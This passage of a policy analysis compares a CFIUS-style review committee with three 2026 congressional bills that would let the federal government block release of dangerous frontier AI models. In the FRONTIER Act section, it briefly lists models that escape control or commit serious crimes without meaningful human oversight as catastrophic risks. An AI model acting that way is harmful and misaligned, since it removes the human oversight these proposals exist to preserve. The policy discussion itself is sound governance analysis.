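Even if the Treasury, the NSA and CAISI all agreed that a model was dangerous, they would have no law written for stopping its release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the center-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory federal vetting to determine whether a model is safe to release. He notes that the United States has long regulated other products before they reach the market if they could affect many people's health and safety.

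Chilukuri thinks the voluntary arrangement can work but doubts it can last. If companies can decide whether to cooperate before releasing the equivalent of a cyberweapon, he wrote, national security depends on the "judgment and goodwill of a few companies." The Brennan Center wants Congress to create and fund an independent authority. In August, senators told the administration that a rigorous review process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They argued that clear rules would give customers a reason to keep using trusted American models.

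The best reply is that blocking an American model may not achieve much. Ferren expects other models to match the hacking abilities of the leading ones soon, and notes that researchers have already reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws with open models. He also doubts that anyone can build a model that is commercially attractive but useless to hackers. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might therefore have to reject every capable American model while foreign ones spread.

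This objection is strong against a permanent ban on a model but weaker against a delay. A few months could be valuable if companies used them to fix the most serious flaws. Ferren is not confident that they would, because schools and water plants often fail to install even ordinary security updates. The benefit of blocking a model therefore depends partly on CISA and the clearinghouse, whoever has the power to block it.

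Supporters of a regulator also disagree about where to put it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would instead let Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm," according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

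### How the foreign-investment committee works

The Treasury already runs a system in which economic and security officials decide cases together, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and some smaller investments and property deals, for threats to national security. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress last revised substantially in 2018.

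The Treasury secretary chairs the committee. The other voting members come from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State, the president's science office and the Office of the US Trade Representative. The director of the National Economic Council can observe. The Treasury normally shares the lead on each case with an agency that knows the subject, such as the Defense Department if the American company makes parts for weapons.

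A full case goes through these steps:

1. The buyer and the American company file a notice. Most filings are voluntary, but the law requires one for some deals that involve sensitive technology or foreign governments.
2. The committee has 45 days to review the deal. The director of national intelligence must give it an analysis of the threat within the first 30.
3. If the committee still has concerns, it can investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances.
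4. The committee clears the deal, negotiates conditions with the companies or refers the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

The whole process can take up to 120 days, though companies sometimes withdraw and refile to get more time. For a simple deal, they can instead file a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days.

The committee received 325 filings in 2024 (209 full notices and 116 declarations), down from 342 the year before, according to its annual reports to Congress. More than half of the notices went on to an investigation, but President Biden blocked only one deal that year. From 1988 to 2025, presidents formally blocked or reversed only about ten deals. The president rarely has to act because companies often change or abandon a deal once they learn that the committee objects.

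The deal Biden blocked in 2024 also shows why companies choose to file with the committee. A Chinese-owned cryptocurrency firm bought land near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming without telling the committee, which began looking into it after a tip from the public. Biden ordered the firm to sell the land about two years after the purchase. Once the committee has cleared a deal, it is normally safe from further action.

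### What would carry over to AI models

The Treasury's record with the committee is a good argument for letting an economic department chair reviews of AI models. The Treasury has to work with the agency that knows most about weapons parts, so it doesn't need the same expertise itself. Similarly, CAISI and the NSA could test a model and report to a committee chaired by the Treasury, with one official responsible for the final decision.

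Unlike the White House task force, the committee also separates intelligence analysis from policy decisions. By law, the director of national intelligence supplies analysis for the committee's cases but has no vote or other policy role in them, because Congress wanted the analysis to be independent of the decision. On AI, Jay Clayton has both an analytical and a policy role.

AI developers would probably welcome the protection that comes with clearance, because under the current framework a developer can complete a review and still receive an export-control letter the following week. Developers might also benefit from a 2014 ruling on CFIUS, in which a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond before losing its property. A similar right might have helped settle the argument over what Amazon's researchers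 found in Fable 5.

A statute would not keep politics out, though. In December 2024 the committee could not agree on whether to let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. Five months later Trump approved it with conditions, under the same law and on much the same facts.

Other parts of the system fit AI models poorly. A president can order a foreign owner to sell a company, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Developers also release and update models so often that they could replace a version before its 120-day review ended. The committee largely studies who the buyer is, which officials can learn from ownership records and intelligence. To review a model, they would have to find out what it can do, which takes technical staff and tests that may not exist yet.

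Congress and the president have broad power over foreign investment, whereas an AI law would mostly restrict American companies selling to American customers. Courts might therefore examine it more closely, especially if developers claimed that it limited speech. But an AI committee would have far fewer cases than the committee that reviews foreign investment, because only about five companies make frontier models. Most importantly, Trump could set up an AI committee by executive order, but only Congress could give it comparable powers to block a release.

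### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of her revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. The details below about emergency orders come from the July version, as described in her office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

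| Proposal | Who would decide | What the government could block | Role of security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security (July version) | Development, release or internal use that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | None in the July summary |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce, relying on independent verification organizations | Release of any advanced model it has not approved | None described by Hashim and colleagues |
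| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary for blocking; CAISI for limits on development | Release of unacceptably dangerous models; growth in capabilities beyond set limits | None described by Hashim and colleagues |

The sponsors chose Commerce, which Trump had given only a consulting role in June, and none of the descriptions puts the Treasury or the NSA in charge. One likely reason is Commerce's work with CAISI. Another may be that Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would have less control over a regulator in the Treasury or the Pentagon.

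Commerce also has a conflict of interest, because Trump has told it to help American companies sell AI abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A regulator inside Commerce would also fall short of the independent authority that the Brennan Center wants, because the president can fire the Commerce secretary at will.

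#### The FRONTIER Act

In the July version, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with cyberweapons and weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verification organization. An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce secretary.

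The secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, or a final one for up to 90 days if the secretary gave the reasons in writing. To renew a final order, the secretary would have to make a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement, according to the bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

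Giving the decision to one official avoids Remler's hydra but gives up CFIUS's range of expertise. The secretary would depend heavily on verifiers that the developers hire.

The July version also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have argued that the risk he cited, access by foreign military intelligence, was of a different kind. A single provisional order under the bill could also have kept Fable 5 offline for the same nineteen days.

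A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, objects that the July bill creates the new under secretary in one line of its definitions section but gives that official a long list of duties. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the summary does not mention Senate confirmation.

Hashim and colleagues note that Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws. The July version would have barred states from adding new rules on frontier models in several areas. Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte led that version, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* also lists Republicans Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin as sponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

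#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Of the three, only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. It would also address much of the criticism of that approach, since developers would know from a public law that they needed approval.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models themselves. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that Sanders found. CAISI, now a small testing center, would become one of the most powerful regulators in the industry. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI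 research.

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs emphasized the draft's civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority." The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how quickly AI is advancing. But CAISI could hardly start sooner without many more staff, and the emergency power would be difficult to use well until CAISI had evaluators.

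Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the new Congress, which should help the sponsors. Trump could still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.
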